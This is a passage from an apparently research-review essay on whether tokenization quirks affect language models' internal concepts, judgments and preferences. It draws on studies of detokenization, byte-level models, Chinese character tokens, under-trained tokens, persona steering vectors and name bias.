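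In Model B, the early layer also marks every word that the tokenizer split, and an extra middle layer subtracts 2 from the score of each marked word. Model B therefore labels "watchable" as criticism whenever the tokenizer splits it. Model A also has an extra middle layer, but that layer does nothing in this task. A researcher tests both models on 100 words, half of them praise. Five of the praise words are mild ones, like "watchable", that the tokenizer splits.

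| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with all layers | 100% | 95% |
| Correct answers without the early layer | 50% | 50% |
| Answers that stay the same without the extra middle layer | 100% | 95% |

Without the early layer, neither model has a word to score, so the score stays at 0 and both answer "criticism" every time. Deleting the early layer therefore doesn't show whether it does one job or two. Removing Model B's extra middle layer leaves 95 of 100 answers unchanged, even though that layer turns a difference in tokens into a different answer. To discover this, the researcher would have to split the same words into different tokens.

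### Predicting the next token in the first layer

Real models also use their first layer for more than one job. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest set of weights that could predict the next token from the current token alone, as a table of common token pairs would. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to make predictions that had a 0.96 correlation with those of such a table. The largest share of these weights was in the first layer's MLP. Removing the subnetwork made the model produce incoherent text that repeated one common token. Removing the same number of random weights, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect.

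They also measured how far each layer's hidden states had turned from the input embeddings toward the states that produce the final prediction. To do this, they fitted a linear map between each pair of layers they compared and took the median angle by which it rotates a vector. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the angle to the input from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the angle to the output from 71 to 46 degrees.

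So the first layer already begins predicting, which the four-stage account places in the second half of the network. It starts before the model has joined a word's fragments, since joining two fragments takes at least five layers in models with GPT-2's kind of position encoding. Losing these basic predictions may also explain part of the damage Lad and colleagues saw when they deleted the first layer.

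Chang and Bergen studied models with up to about a billion parameters. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) covers larger ones, using a version of the logit lens with an extra trained step for each layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked next tokens were among the ten most common in the language, compared with about 33% at the last layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions. This is weaker evidence than the subnetworks, because a lens trained to match the final output would favour common tokens whenever a hidden state contained little information about that output.

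### Skipping, repeating and looping layers

Recent work places the clearest boundary near the middle of the network. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B while it processed ten mathematics problems. Skipping a layer at earlier tokens changed what the model computed at later ones if the layer was in the first half of the network, but barely did so if it was in the second half. The second-half layers still mattered for the model's prediction at the position where they were skipped. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models of several sizes and with different kinds of training also make limited use of their depth.

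This supports dividing the layers into two parts, but it doesn't support a core isolated from tokens. Csordás and colleagues also replaced the hidden state at one token's position with an uninformative average, at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In an arithmetic problem, the answer depended on the information at every token's position until about halfway through the network. The hidden states at those positions contained more than the original tokens by then, but later layers still used them one position at a time.

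The layers that choose between answers also seem to overlap with those that prepare tokens for output. On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options reached the top of the ranking in the first half of the network and that the model settled on one of them in the second half. They checked this by patching a hidden state from a question about sentiment into a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one.

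Other experiments change how often layers run. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reported that repeating layers 18 to 22 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy on part of a knowledge test without retraining. The segments that the model could skip or repeat mostly matched groups of layers with similar outputs, which fits the idea of stages. But *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) found that many different sequences of layers can produce a correct answer to the same input, and that some of them correct mistakes the full network makes. A middle layer can evidently do its work at more than one place in the sequence.

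In models designed to run the same layers several times, a stage need not correspond to a particular depth. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, measured how widely each layer's attention spreads over the preceding tokens. Ouro loops its whole stack of layers, and each pass repeats a pattern that ordinary Llama models go through once. Looped models converted from ordinary ones keep the opening stage in the layers before the loop and the closing stage in the layers after it. Another looped model, Huginn, didn't resemble any of the ordinary models in the comparison.

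These results make it more plausible that stages are real kinds of computation. They also show that computation typical of early layers can recur after a model has run through all its layers once. But the spread of attention is only a rough sign of detokenization, so looped models may not rejoin their tokens on each pass.

### Models that read the tokens again

Some recent models receive information about tokens a second time, deeper in the network. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, a large table of vectors for short sequences of tokens. At each position, the model uses the last few tokens to look up a vector and adds it to the hidden state. A gate scales the vector down when it doesn't fit the context. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses Engram in blocks 2 and 15. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that the choice of table row depends only on the tokens, not on the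 hidden state.

Engram first merges some tokens that differ only in form, such as a word with and without a capital letter, which removes one source of token quirks. But it doesn't rejoin a word that has been split into fragments. If "table" is split into "ta" and "ble", the model looks up a row for those fragments in block 15 as well as in block 2, even if its early layers have already recovered the whole word. The gate may suppress the result, but it can't fetch the row for the intact word.

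*NGM* (2026) describes a lookup in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next similar to Engram's, and *FactorEngram* (2026) explains that Google's Gemma 3n receives token-specific vectors at several layers. In models like these, one can't assume that token identity is confined to the first few layers.

### What a protective boundary would need

For a boundary to protect the core, everything the core learns about the input would have to pass through a narrow channel that transmits which word arrived and nothing about how the tokenizer split it. Let z(w, s) be what the channel passes on for word w under split s. The requirement is that

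z(w, s) = z(w, s′) for any two splits s and s′

and that the core has no other access to the input. It would then receive exactly the same thing under both splits, so no concept it activated and no judgment it made could differ between them. If later layers could also look at the fragments directly, the guarantee would fail, however well the channel worked.

A hidden state in Llama 2-7B has room to record both a word and how it was split into tokens. Picking one word out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, and the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each comes to 65,536 bits. Context takes up much of that space, and rounding errors make some of it unusable, but the rest is still ample for both.

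Nor does the additive design of the residual stream remove that record. Let x(l) and x′(l) be the hidden states at a word's last token after layer l, when the word arrives whole and in pieces, and let u(l) and u′(l) be what layer l adds in each case. After L layers, the difference between the two states is

x(L) − x′(L) = [x(0) − x′(0)] + Σ [u(l) − u′(l)]

where the sum runs over all L layers. The difference between the embeddings disappears only if the layers cancel it. Training encourages that only as far as the remaining difference makes predictions worse, and since models mostly see canonical tokenization in training, they get little practice with other splits. Even then, the earlier fragments would keep their own positions.

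A model may learn to keep differences in tokenization in directions that its concepts don't use, but researchers have to check this for each model. They also can't assume that the boundary between stages is always at the same depth, because the number of layers needed to join tokens into words varies with position encoding. In Llama-3.2-3B, many words become decodable only in later layers.

### Models with a separate byte encoder

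Two designs without a tokenizer come closer to having such a channel. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) and *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) describe models that read bytes, the basic units of stored text. In each model, a small encoder turns the bytes into a shorter sequence of chunks and passes a representation of each chunk to a much larger central network. A small decoder then turns that network's output back into bytes.

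The Byte Latent Transformer relies on a separate small model that predicts each next byte, and it starts a new chunk where that prediction is very uncertain. The model by Hwang and colleagues, H-Net, learns its boundaries along with everything else. It compares each position with the one before:

p(t) = ½ [1 − cos(q(t), k(t − 1))]

Here q(t) and k(t − 1) are vectors computed from the encoder's output at the two positions, and a new chunk starts where p(t) is at least 0.5. H-Net can also stack two rounds of chunking. In one example, the second round grouped "the backbone" into one chunk and "such as" into another.

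Both models handle damaged text better than comparable models with tokenizers. The damage included missing letters, repeated letters and random capitals. The table gives accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Normal text | Damaged text |
|---|---|---|
| Byte Latent Transformer, 8 billion parameters | 80.6% | 64.3% |
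| Llama 3 design with the same training data | 79.1% | 56.9% |
| H-Net with two rounds of chunking | 62.2% | 40.9% |
| Tokenized transformer with matched computation | 58.0% | 32.3% |

Llama 3.1, trained on 16 times as much text, also scored 64.3% on the damaged passages, so a model with a tokenizer can make up this difference with more data.

Neither design meets the requirement for a protective boundary. The vectors that reach the central network are wide, and the encoder learns to put in them whatever improves prediction. Pagnoni and colleagues in fact chose parts of their design to "maximize information flow" between the byte-level modules and the central network, which is the opposite of blocking it. Both models also have a path around the central network, through which the encoder's detailed states reach the decoder directly. In H-Net, the decoder's input is

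z = Dechunk(ẑ) + Linear(x̂)

where ẑ comes from the central network and x̂ from the encoder. The path lets the decoder write exact spellings without the central network having to store them, but it also means that surface detail can affect the output even when the central network is unaffected.

The way text is divided still matters without a tokenizer. The Byte Latent Transformer tends to make longer chunks in repetitive text, such as a list of multiple-choice questions, so the same word can fall into different chunks in different places. After training, Pagnoni and colleagues lowered the threshold for starting a new chunk, and the model did better on their tasks, although it also did more computation because there were more chunks.

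Even if the encoder removed every trace of how a word was split into tokens, it could still pass the wrong word to the core. The core might also have learned less during training about words the encoder handled badly than about words it handled well.

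## Whether tokenization changes the concepts a model learns

The fourth premise is that what a model learns about a concept doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the words for it. Detokenization experiments can't settle this, because researchers run them on models already trained on one tokenizer's splits. By the time a researcher patches a hidden state, any effect those splits had on what the later layers learned is already fixed.

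Those splits could shape what a model learns about a concept by making different words share embeddings. Every word that contains a given token uses the same embedding for it, so training on one of these words also changes a vector used to build the others. The early layers can learn to tell the words apart by their remaining tokens, but they get little training on rare words. The opposite problem arises when a word has its own token. GPT-4's tokenizer has single tokens for "government", "governance" and "governor", so nothing in the input shows the model that all three contain "govern". It has to learn that they are related from the contexts in which they appear.

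### Chinese characters that share a token

Chinese offers a way to separate a word's tokens from its meaning. Its characters contain components called semantic radicals, which often hint at the meaning. For example, the characters for "tea" and "stem" both contain the grass radical. Computers typically store a Chinese character as three bytes, and the standard that assigns these bytes lists characters by radical. Characters with the same radical therefore often begin with the same bytes, and a tokenizer that splits them tends to give them the same first token. But some characters share only a first token, and others share only a radical.

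Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, used these mismatches to test OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each character in the test had four partners, matched as closely as possible for frequency. For GPT-4o, the partners of "camel" were these:

| Partner of "camel" | Same radical | Same first token |
|---|---|---|
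| "spotted horse" | Yes | Yes |
| "extra horse" | Yes | No |
| "tailbone" | No | Yes |
| "falcon" | No | No |

Haslett asked the models to rate how similar the two characters in each pair were in meaning, from 1 for totally unrelated to 5 for very similar. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the score was the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each. Llama's interface didn't reveal probabilities, so Haslett used the rating it wrote. A regression then estimated how much each kind of similarity contributed:

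rating = b₀ + b₁ · token + b₂ · radical + b₃ · context

The variables "token" and "radical" are 0.5 for pairs that share one and −0.5 for pairs that don't, so b₁ is how many points a shared token adds when the other two variables stay the same. "Context" is the similarity of the two characters in FastText, an older model that represents words by the contexts they occur in. FastText treats each character as a whole here, so shared bytes can't affect its scores.

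In another task, Haslett showed the models five characters and asked which one was not like the others. Four always shared both a radical and a first token, and the fifth varied in the same four ways as the partners of "camel". The table gives the effect of a shared first token in both tasks.

| Model | Pairs rated | Points added to the similarity rating | Change in the probability of picking the fifth character |
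|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5,144 | 0.592 | −0.294 |
| GPT-4o | 520 | 0.264 | −0.455 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 816 | 0.744 | −0.425 |

The notes under the paper's tables give the two values as 0.05 and −0.05, which would make these effects a tenth as large. Those values are almost certainly misprints. If they were correct, the reported standard errors would imply that Llama's whole-number ratings barely differed from the regression's predictions.

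Sharing a token has a large effect, even though the token carries no meaning. In Llama, a shared token raised the rating about as much as a shared radical, which added 0.723 points. In GPT-4o, a shared radical added 0.546 points, about twice as much as a shared token. When Haslett asked directly whether two characters had the same radical, GPT-4o and Llama answered "yes" more often for pairs that shared only a token than for pairs that shared only a radical.

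The differences between the models' results don't show which model is more easily misled, because each was tested on different characters. GPT-4 splits 89% of the 4,895 characters in the database that Haslett used, including everyday ones such as those for "tea" and "hug". GPT-4o splits 57% and Llama 64%, and the characters they split tend to be rarer.

### Whole characters and word endings

A larger vocabulary gives more characters their own tokens, which keeps them from sharing tokens with other characters, but it may also make shared radicals harder for a model to recognize. Haslett compared characters that a model receives as one token with characters that it receives as three single bytes. For pairs that shared a radical, GPT-4 gave the answer "yes" an average probability of 0.986 when the characters were in bytes and 0.219 when they were single tokens. The figures for GPT-4o were 0.999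 and 0.432, although only 17 pairs in bytes were available for it. The models did worse on the single-token characters even though these are more common on average.

The odd-one-out task gave a similar result. When one of five characters had a different radical from the rest, GPT-4 picked it with a probability of 0.987 if the characters were split into bytes and 0.409 if each was a single token. Haslett concludes that longer tokens hide useful information about how a character is written.

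That is a loss of knowledge about form, which may or may not affect what a model learns about meaning. A model can learn the concept of tea without learning that the character for tea contains the grass radical. The models may also have done well on characters split into bytes by comparing tokens, since characters with the same radical nearly always begin with the same byte.

Haslett then looked for a similar effect in twelve European languages. Each question listed five words, four of which ended in the same suffix and had that suffix as their final token. In one English example, the four were "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping". The fifth word, "whimpering", has the same suffix, but GPT-4's tokenizer ends it with the token "pering".

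| Fifth word | GPT-4 and GPT-4o pick it | Llama 3.1 picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Same suffix, same final token | about 20% | about 20% |
| Same suffix, different final token | 34% | 26% |
| Different suffix | over 90% | about 60% |

With five words, guessing would give 20%. The difference between the first two rows was significant in English for all three models, so ample training text doesn't remove it. When Haslett analysed each language separately, the difference was not significant for Llama in Finnish, French, German, Hungarian or Swedish. The question also doesn't specify how the words should be alike. The result is good evidence that the models use tokens to group words, but it doesn't show that they misunderstand "whimpering".

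### Altered concepts or misreadings

The similarity ratings are the strongest part of this evidence because the question was about meaning. They have three possible explanations, one for each kind of damage a token quirk might do. Training may have altered the model's concepts, pushing "camel" and "tailbone" closer together because their characters share a token. The early layers may have misread a rare character by joining its tokens badly, so that the hidden state still mostly reflects the shared first token. Or the model may have represented both characters correctly but judged them more similar because the same token appeared twice in the question.

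Haslett acknowledges that the experiments can't show whether the models still use the tokens when they process a character or whether the inflated similarity is left over from training. The experiments also tested characters in isolation, and Haslett expects context to reduce the effect. For example, a sentence about a desert caravan would make the meaning of the character for "camel" fairly clear.

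Misreading is a natural explanation for GPT-4o and Llama, because the characters they split are mostly rare. It fits GPT-4 less well, because that model splits nearly every character and still showed a large effect. GPT-4's ratings also rose strongly with FastText similarity, so it evidently recognized many of the characters. But neither fact rules out the third explanation, that the model compares tokens directly. The work on copying showed that some attention heads do attend to earlier occurrences of the current token.

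Llama's weights are public, so researchers could separate effects the model has learned from those that arise while it reads. They could take two characters that normally share a first token and give the model one of them as three single-byte tokens, which would keep the text the same but remove the shared token. If the model still rated the pair as too similar, the similarity would be part of what it had learned. If the rating fell to the level of other pairs, the concepts were probably intact. Splitting a character the same way in pairs that never shared a token would show how much the unusual split lowers ratings by itself.

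All three models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. Haslett describes a trend toward vocabularies that split fewer characters, and the tokenizer of the Chinese model family Qwen already split them very rarely. When fewer characters are split, shared tokens can affect fewer of them, but the model loses information about the written form of more characters.

### Training models that differ only in their tokenizer

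To find out how tokenization affects training, researchers can train models that differ only in their tokenizer. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) did this with fourteen existing tokenizers, ranging from one that reads single bytes to ones with more than 250,000 tokens. Each model had about a billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and trained on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Tokens that appeared in more than one vocabulary started with the same embedding in each model that used them.

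The researchers then wrote 40 simple questions, such as one about the capital of France, and had native speakers translate them and make altered versions. The alterations included typing errors, missing accents, letters from another alphabet that look the same, and decorative fonts. They scored each model by the share of its accuracy that it lost:

relative drop = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered versions) / accuracy on originals

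The average drop ranged from 17% to 27% depending on the tokenizer. TokenMonster, which has only 32,000 tokens and was built from English text alone, had the smallest drop. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it does well because it limits the number of ways the same word can be split. When they trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokenizer, the drops were 26%, 26% and 22%, so size helped little.

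These scores measure how well a model copes with damaged text. A model that fails on a misspelled question but answers the original correctly has the relevant concept and has misread the question. Accuracy on the original questions is more relevant to the fourth premise, and the models agreed fairly well on those. More than 70% of them answered each question correctly, whatever their tokenizer. But the researchers deliberately chose easy questions that most models would get right, so the agreement is weak evidence that the models learned the same concepts.

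A tokenizer also affects what a model learns indirectly, by changing how much text it is trained on. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, but a token contains more text in some vocabularies than in others. The byte-level model was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, and the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer on 471. A model trained on less text about a subject may learn less about it, even if its early layers correctly combine the tokens of every word. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text, the differences in robustness remained.

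### Languages with little training text

A larger study suggests that tokenization matters most when the model has little text to learn from. For *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. In the main comparison, one model per tokenizer, each had 1.27 billion parameters and learned 31 languages from the same mixture of text. They scored the models in bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

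bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

In all 31 languages, changing the tokenizer changed the score more than changing the random seed did. Scores tended to vary more across tokenizers in languages with less training text (rank correlation −0.52). Chinese was the main exception, with the sixth-largest share of the text but the most variation. Languages with less text also tend to use different writing systems from those with more, so the study can't fully separate the effect of writing system from that of the amount of text.

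Leaving a language out of the text used to build the tokenizer made predictions worse in all the languages, most of all in Chinese and Korean. Predictions also got worse in languages with little training text when the researchers gave those languages more influence over the vocabulary. Tamil received the largest share in one version, and its predictions worsened the most, by 0.267 bits per byte. Meister and colleagues suspect that the models had too little Tamil text to learn good embeddings for all the extra tokens. The decline was about half as large when there was enough training text that no document had to be repeated, which supports their explanation.

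Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Compression*, found a similar contrast between languages. They trained models with six tokenizers on mostly English text at two scales, 337 to 566 million parameters and 2.6 to 3.2 billion. The choice of tokenizer had a negligible effect on English tasks but consistently affected translation between English and Czech, German, Russian and Chinese. A small model with a multilingual tokenizer could translate better than a model nearly five times its size with a tokenizer built mainly for English.

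Both studies measure performance, and Meister and colleagues explicitly limit their conclusions to how well models predict text. A model may predict Tamil badly because its concepts are weak, it knows too little Tamil grammar, or it has trouble producing long sequences of fragments. The results make it more likely that tokenization alters concepts in languages with little text, since poor embeddings and few examples would both hinder learning, but neither study detects such a change.

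### What a word gains from its own token

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model would treat a single word, such as "hello", if its tokenizer had no token for the whole word. Comparing words that have their own token with words that don't would be misleading, because tokenizers give single tokens to the most common strings.

Their solution uses the order in which byte-pair encoding adds tokens to a vocabulary until it reaches the chosen size, for instance 32,000. A string that would have been the 32,001st token is almost as common as the 32,000th, but the model receives it in two pieces. The researchers let the procedure run past the stopping point to see which strings would have come next, and then compared strings on either side. With k as a string's place in the order and K as the stopping point, they fitted

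average log-probability = f(k) + ψ · [k ≤ K]

where f is a smooth trend and the bracket is 1 for strings that got their own token and 0 for the rest. The jump at the stopping point, ψ, is the effect of having a token.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability of these strings was −7.72 with a token and −10.60 without one. The difference of 2.88 means that the model assigned a string about 17 times as much probability when it had its own token. The effect was smaller in models with 340 and 850 million parameters, falling to a factor of about 2.7 in the largest. It grew during most of the small model's training and didn't shrink as the larger models trained. Lesci and colleagues also prove that the effect would be zero in a model that had learned the distribution of text perfectly, so the effect they measured comes from imperfect learning.

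This is the clearest causal evidence that tokenization during training has a lasting effect. The effect is on the probability of writing a string, though, and it could arise entirely at the output. A model that writes a word as two tokens has to predict both, and it can lose some probability at each step. It might represent the word's meaning accurately and still give the first token slightly less probability. The largest of these models is also very small by current standards, and the effect barely changed between 340 and 850 million parameters, so the size of the effect in a current model is hard to guess.

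### Tokens that the model barely learned

The most extreme effects of tokenization on learning come from under-trained tokens, which are in the vocabulary but rarely or never appear in the text the model learns from. They arise because developers build the tokenizer before training the model, and often use different text to build it. Any string that is common enough in the tokenizer's text can get a token, even if it comes from a single source. Several long tokens in the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a coding model, came from one document that repeated a string of mock Latin to show how long a variable name can be. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate pieces it merges into longer tokens. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary includes "TheNitrome", which is part of the username "TheNitromeFan" but hardly ever occurs by itself.

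Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed the first automated method for finding such tokens across many models. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token notorious for making models behave strangely. In many models, training shrinks every input embedding slightly at each step, and only the tokens that occur in the text get pushed back. An embedding close to zero is therefore a sign that the model hardly ever saw the token. This doesn't work for models that use one table for both input and output. For those, Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused and looked for others that pointed the same way:

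distance(i) = 1 − (E_i · u) / (‖E_i‖ ‖u‖)

Here E_i is the embedding of token i and u is the average embedding of the unused tokens. The researchers then asked each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens and counted those it gave a probability below 1%. These were typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

One of the main causes of under-trained tokens was a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX-20B, whose developers used the same text for both, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo, which used the same tokenizer but different training text, had 178. *From Where Words Come* (2026) later examined three code models and found that the kind of under-trained token also varied. Most of those in CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder were non-Latin words or characters, while 44% of those examined in StarCoder2 came from variable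 names.

Tokens that cause trouble are still common. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) tested the whole vocabulary of ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, by asking each model to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed at least one test, and between about 7% and 10% failed the repetition test. For Llama-3.1-8B, the repetition failure rate was about 9%, while Land and Bartolo confirmed problems with only 0.4% of tokens in the closely related Llama 3 8B. This difference doesn't mean that the problem has grown since 2024, because Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspicious tokens and used a much stricter threshold. Many of the failures in *GlitchPatch* are probably ordinary mistakes with tokens that appeared often enough in training.

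They also tried to repair the failures without changing the models. For each bad token, they searched for another way to write the same string using tokens that had passed all three tests, and substituted it whenever the bad token appeared in the input. On average, this fixed 85% of the bad tokens. One bad token was "fortawesome", part of the name of an icon library. A model that received it as a single token described a game about building forts, but gave a relevant answer when the same string was written with other tokens.

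The repair also helped with questions about meaning. In five models, accuracy on questions about things whose names contained bad tokens rose from 43.7% to 69.3%. The repair did not change the weights, so the models must have already had much of the knowledge they needed to answer. Most of the errors it fixed were therefore misreadings, although they originated in training. The models had never learned what to do with a particular token, but they had learned about the thing itself from text in which the tokenizer split the name differently.

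The remaining failures are harder to interpret. A model may know little about an obscure software library because its name was hard to learn from, or because few people have written about it. The choice of split also mattered. In three models, undoing only the last merge that formed the token fixed about 40% of cases, less than half as many as the best split the researchers could find. A model can evidently have a concept but fail to access it without a suitable set of tokens.

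### Replacing the tokenizer

One way to test whether a network's concepts are closely tied to its tokens is to give it a new tokenizer, which should ruin the network if they are. In 2020, Mikel Artetxe and colleagues did something close to this with a model that had learned only English. They froze all its layers and trained a new table of embeddings on ordinary text in another language. The resulting model was competitive with one that had learned many languages together from the start, though its frozen layers had learned only from English tokens.

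That model was small and of an older kind, trained to fill in missing words, but later work has gone further with models that generate text. Kaplan and colleagues could replace many multi-token words with single vectors without changing the network. *Bolmo* (2025) describes a family of byte-reading models converted from existing models that read tokens. The converted models, at 1 and 7 billion parameters, match or surpass leading models with tokenizers at that scale. Converting the base model took additional training, but versions of the original model that developers had trained to follow instructions could then be converted without any more. What those versions had learned from tokens evidently still worked when the input was bytes.

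This is good evidence that a network can use its concepts without the tokens it learned them from. It is weaker evidence for the fourth premise, which is about whether tokens shaped those concepts in the first place. Suppose a model had come to treat "camel" and "tailbone" as slightly similar because their characters shared a token. If a developer kept the network and replaced the tokenizer, the network would keep the mistaken similarity. The new model could score as well as the old one on every benchmark and still have the same distortions.

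### Concepts shared across languages

Words for the same thing in Spanish, Chinese and English usually share no tokens. If a model represents them all in the same way, no single way of splitting a word into tokens can have determined that representation. The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the concept heads that carried a Spanish word into Chinese both suggest that models have such shared representations.

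Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues generalized such findings in 2024 as the semantic hub hypothesis. They proposed that a model's middle layers place inputs with the same meaning close together, whatever their language or type of data. When they applied the logit lens to these layers, it often showed words from the model's main language, usually English, even if the input was in another language. This happened in ordinary models, without retraining.

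A shared representation could protect a concept from a bad split in one language. If the tokenizer splits the Tamil word for a heart attack badly, the model can still learn about heart attacks from English and French, and then only has to connect the Tamil word to that concept. This protection depends on good sources in other languages, so it would do little for a local custom, person or medicine whose name appears mostly in one language and always in the same awkward fragments. "Close together" also leaves room for small differences, and Haslett's effects were small, at less than one point on a five-point scale.

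### What remains of the fourth premise

It is plausible that token quirks leave common concepts unaffected. These concepts appear in many words, languages and contexts, which are tokenized differently, so a quirk in any single word is unlikely to shape what the model learns. Repairs of bad tokens support this, since they showed that much of the knowledge that seemed to be missing was already in the model.

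The premise that token quirks leave a model's concepts unaffected is doubtful for rare words and for languages with little training text. A tokenizer affects how much text a model reads, how well it learns the embeddings and how likely it is to write a word. All of these effects come from training, and it would be surprising if none of them ever changed the model's concepts. But no study discussed here has isolated such a change. Haslett comes closest but can't exclude the other two explanations, and the controlled experiments measure prediction and robustness.

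The models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained would allow a better test. All fourteen learned some Chinese, but their tokenizers divide characters differently, so the same two characters may share a first token in one model and share no tokens in another. Researchers could place the characters in sentences that make their meanings clear, then compare how close their representations are in the middle layers of each model. If sharing a token during training brings concepts together, the representations should be closer in models where the characters share a token, even with the same sentences and network design. The models would need to be trained on equal amounts of text, because otherwise some would have learned more Chinese than others.

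## Whether token effects reach judgments and preferences

The fifth premise, that tokenization leaves a model's judgments and preferences unaffected, matters most for alignment and has the least direct evidence. Detokenization studies measure whether a model recovers a word, predicts the same next token and still answers factual questions correctly, but not how it evaluates a person or chooses between options that have no correct answer.

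Robustness on factual questions is weak evidence about such choices, because a model that knows the answer gives it a large lead. Suppose a model chooses between A and B, and its score for A is higher by m. The probability that it chooses A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If m is 4, as it might be for a well-known capital city, the probability is 98.2%. An unusual split that lowers m by 0.5 reduces it to 97.1%, and a benchmark would record no change. If m is 0, as it might be for two job applicants with the same record, the same shift reduces the probability from 50% to 37.8%. A token effect too small to show up in a test of knowledge could therefore have a large effect on a close decision.

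### Where researchers can read values and traits

Defenders of the peripheral view can point out that values and character traits seem to appear well after the early layers. To find a trait, researchers typically average a model's hidden states while it shows the trait and subtract the average while it doesn't. The difference, v, is called a steering vector. Researchers use ⟨h, v⟩, how far a hidden state h extends along v, to measure the trait, and they add v to the hidden state to push the model toward it. Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues described in 2025, are steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

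In later work, the best layers for steering are mostly in the middle of the network or somewhat beyond. *PERSONA* (2026) tested five of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, and Layer 20 worked best for eight of ten traits. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that persona directions in the same model change sharply at Layer 20 and then stay stable. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) reported that probes for the basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory did poorly in the early layers of Llama 3 8B. It steered Layers 11 to 26, leaving out the final layers because interventions there made the text less fluent. An exception is Gemma 2 9B, for which *BACH-V* (2026) used Layer 8 of 42, although it used central layers for the other five models it studied.

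The best layer for probing a trait is a poor guide to where the model uses it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that probes for truthfulness and sentiment worked about equally well at every layer tested from three-eighths of the way up the network. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), the best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100% of the network's depth across three models, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%. Some directions are also better for probing than for steering. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Frising and Balcells that found this for the Big Five personality traits.

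Even if a trait had a precise location in the middle layers, it could still depend on tokens, because the hidden states there are built from what earlier layers wrote. Let h and h′ be the hidden states for the same text under two different splits. The trait readings differ by

⟨h, v⟩ − ⟨h′, v⟩ = ⟨h − h′, v⟩

This is zero only if the difference between the states has no component along v. Busigin and Pinter's best-joined words had an average canonicity of 0.97. At a cosine of 0.97, the part of the split word's state perpendicular to the whole word's state is still about 24% as long as the split word's state. Most of that part may have nothing to do with any trait. Researchers could check by measuring how much of it lies along known persona vectors, but none of the persona vector work described here does this.

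### First names with one token or several

First names are a natural test case because a model should often treat two people alike whatever their names are. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) asked whether models treat names differently because of the groups associated with them or the number of tokens they take. The two are hard to separate because names common among white people and men are more likely to be single tokens.

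The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where changing the name shouldn't change the correct answer. For each name, they measured how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word. With "Nichelle" in the question, for example, it chose wrong answers containing "violent" in 183 of 5,457 cases. Each name had a list of 736 such rates. The researchers then tested whether they could tell one group of names from another using only these lists. An accuracy of about 50% would mean that the model treated the groups alike.

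For BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words, the accuracy was close to 100% in most comparisons, including those between names associated with the same race and gender but split into different numbers of tokens. The effects were weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2. Balancing the names in the data used to fine-tune BERT for this task didn't remove the differences, so they probably came from its original training.

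Near-perfect accuracy requires a consistent difference between two groups, but the difference can be small. The difference may also have little to do with tokens, because a name with its own token usually appears more often in the model's training data, in more contexts and as the name of more famous people. These differences alone could make a model treat the name differently. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, collected 300,000 responses from six models and found that the models preferred popular names, along with names that were older, white and less stereotypically male. A preference for popular names will look like a preference for unsplit names unless a study compares names that are equally popular. An and Rudinger's main comparisons controlled for race and gender but not for popularity.

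### Matching names for frequency

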